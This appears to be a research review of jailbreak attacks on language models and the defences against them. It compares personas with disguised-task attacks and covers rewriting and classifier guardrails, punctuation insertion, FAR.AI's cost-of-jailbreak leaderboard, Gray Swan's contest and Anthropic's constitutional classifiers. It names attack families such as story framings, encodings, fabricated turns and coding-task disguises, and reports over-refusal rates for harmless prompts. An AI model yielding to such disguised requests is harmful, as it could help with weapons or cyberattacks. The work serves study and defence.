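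Some famous jailbreaks now do worse than this baseline. Three fixed personas, including DAN, succeeded on at most 1% of requests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests succeeded on 7% and 5%. The best template for disguising a request as another task succeeded on 98% and 60%. With the same limit of 36 queries, plain requests succeeded on only 8% and 6%, so repetition does not explain the difference. Luo and Han think the fixed personas probably failed because of safety training against them. If so, that training did not protect the models against disguised tasks. The models may also have learned to refuse any request that uses a persona, even a harmless one, but a test with only harmful requests cannot show this.

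Luo and Han dropped the personas and tested defences against five attacks that still worked well on undefended models. Their most protective combination screened the prompt, reworded it and then screened the answer. It reduced the attacks' success rates by an average of 97.4% on two older models. Even if all the remaining success came from one attack, that attack would keep at most 13% of its original success rate (5 × 2.6%). The reduction was 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose from zero to about 8%. Luo and Han did not adapt the attacks to the defences, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past several detectors at once.

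*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence much like Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting guardrail. A model reads any text in an image, restates the request in plain language, and passes it to a separate classifier. Broomfield and colleagues had tried theirs on only two image formats, whereas Zhang and colleagues used eleven ways of encoding requests in text or images and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. By that measure, the ASR on Qwen2.5-VL was 89% without a defence and 68% with rewriting and the best classifier.

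Screening the text again before the rewriting step lowered the ASR to 43% with that classifier, but the system then refused 83% of borderline harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the undefended model. The average success rate of a single attack understates the danger. With the best classifier and no rewriting, individual attacks succeeded 17% to 20% of the time on average, but at least one attack worked for 66% of requests on one model and 82% on the other.

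Zhang and colleagues also held out four published attacks, adding them six weeks after they had fixed the wording of the rewriting instructions. On those four, rewriting gave a statistically significant improvement in eight of the ten combinations of classifier and model. On all eleven attacks together, no improvement remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the difference came from one earlier attack, which presents the request as a coding task. Rewriting raised its success rate from 36% to 52%, apparently because it removed clues a classifier could use. Without that attack, nine of the ten improvements were significant. Holding attacks back makes it less likely that researchers fitted the defence to them, but later attacks are not necessarily harder. The four held-back attacks also came from existing literature, so the classifiers' developers may already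 have known about them.

Changing the requests made much less difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 requests they had not used while designing the defence, and none of 32 comparisons with the original results showed a significant change after correction. Testing many new requests in the same formats would not have exposed the weakness that the coding attack revealed.

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that inserts punctuation at selected points in a prompt, to disrupt the exact text that a jailbreak relies on while leaving an ordinary question readable. A program evolved the insertion rule by trying many versions and keeping those that made answers to jailbreaks less harmful. The researchers then tested the rule on 33 open models and 22 types of attack, scoring each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance.

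The average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring at least 8 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The median for one cipher attack dropped from 9 to 2, but the median for suffixes found by random search dropped only from 10 to 8. Training had included all 22 types of attack with other requests, so the defence failed on the suffixes even though their format was known. An attacker should also be able to optimise such suffixes again easily with the defence in place. Reš and colleagues did not test this and do not claim that the defence would resist it.

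Inserting punctuation lowered the average helpfulness score for ordinary questions only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. These were short factual questions from Quora, so the result does not show how inserted punctuation would affect computer code or a long story, or whether it makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### The cost of breaking a commercial model

A developer who accepts that a determined attacker will eventually succeed can still try to make success expensive. FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 estimates the cost of a successful attack on commercial models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, including story framings, fabricated earlier turns, encodings and follow-up messages, which can be validly combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker assembled by hand.

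The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per area, and only those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 others. Those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak, which is a strict standard for a reusable format, if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

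The table gives the results. Its cost estimates for the two models that attackers broke come from Timm and colleagues, and the lower limit for the other two comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
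|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations of techniques were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly combined a few techniques that tend to work and left out those that add nothing.

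A universal jailbreak could still exist despite the zero successes. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them about 5% of the time, and 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. All 500 expert combinations also failed, which makes such a high share less plausible. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged successful. If they missed that share of every attack's successes, a combination that worked on 75% of requests would score about 57% and would not count.

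The test also excluded attacks that adjust their prompts in response to the model. Timm and colleagues left these out because they are expensive, although they expect them to work better against the strongest models. The two models that held up therefore resisted new combinations of known techniques, which is harder than resisting a list of old prompts but easier than resisting an adaptive attacker. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers had broken every leading system they tried, though for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

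The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. If the developer had made the model resist the formats themselves, one would expect improvement in every area. It seems more likely that the developer added protection for biology specifically, through either training or a filter.

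Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, covers some newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical and biological weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, which count formats that work on most requests.

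Gray Swan also held a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 26% chance of at least one success. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, and they averaged about 133 successes each, presumably in part because they reused attacks that had worked.

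### What a test of a commercial model measures

A prompt to a commercial model may pass through an input classifier, the model itself, a monitor of its reasoning and an output classifier. Companies can also apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Luo and Han avoided the strongest commercial models partly because this would make results inconsistent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for commercial models, discusses refusals by the model separately from those by the developer's interface.

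Very different systems can have the same attack success rate. Suppose one company's model refuses 60% of attacks and its classifier blocks 95% of the rest. Attacks succeed 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of the time. At another company, the model refuses 95% and the classifier blocks 60% of the rest, which also gives 2%. Only the second company has a model that is robust on its own.

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cannot be credited to training on jailbreak formats. To measure the effect of that training, a company would have to train two copies of a model, one with the formats and one without, and attack both with the classifiers switched off.

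### What developers do

Google DeepMind's Shah and colleagues regard adversarial training as a basic measure that is not enough by itself. Their approach to misuse also includes monitoring and access restrictions.

Anthropic relies heavily on constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and answers. Its researchers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, have language models generate examples of both, and train the classifiers on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that hired attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the test questions.

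The early version refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. A later version increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a protected model to the public in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak that a selected group had missed in a longer test.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with the conversation before it. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system also uses probes on the model's activations. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and performed well in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

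Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of both companies' newer models to more than a year of work on such layers. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by switching off any of the layers.

### Classifiers, quick patches and new formats

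One reason to use outside classifiers is that a company can update them quickly, without retraining the main model. Classifiers that read the model's answer depend less on the format of the prompt, but an attacker may get the model to disguise what it writes. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, where the harmful content may appear in plain language.

Layers of defense can add a lot of protection if they fail on different attacks. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent. But attackers can look for prompts that defeat the layers one at a time. FAR.AI's page *model evaluation* describes an attack of this kind that succeeded 71% of the time against layered filters that conventional attacks had never beaten. The high success rates of Nasr and colleagues against detectors show that classifiers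 also have trouble with unfamiliar formats.

Developers who rely on quick patching accept that some new formats will succeed. Peng and colleagues' Rapid Response showed that one observed attack can be enough to block most close variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Bug bounties, which pay people for such reports, help only if the finder takes part. An attacker who keeps a working format private can go on using it until the company notices.

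Companies also have to decide which jailbreak reports are urgent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A reusable format would presumably rate high on scope. Timm and colleagues recommend that companies turn such a format into a template and test it in combination with others, because a patch for the original prompt may not cover those combinations.
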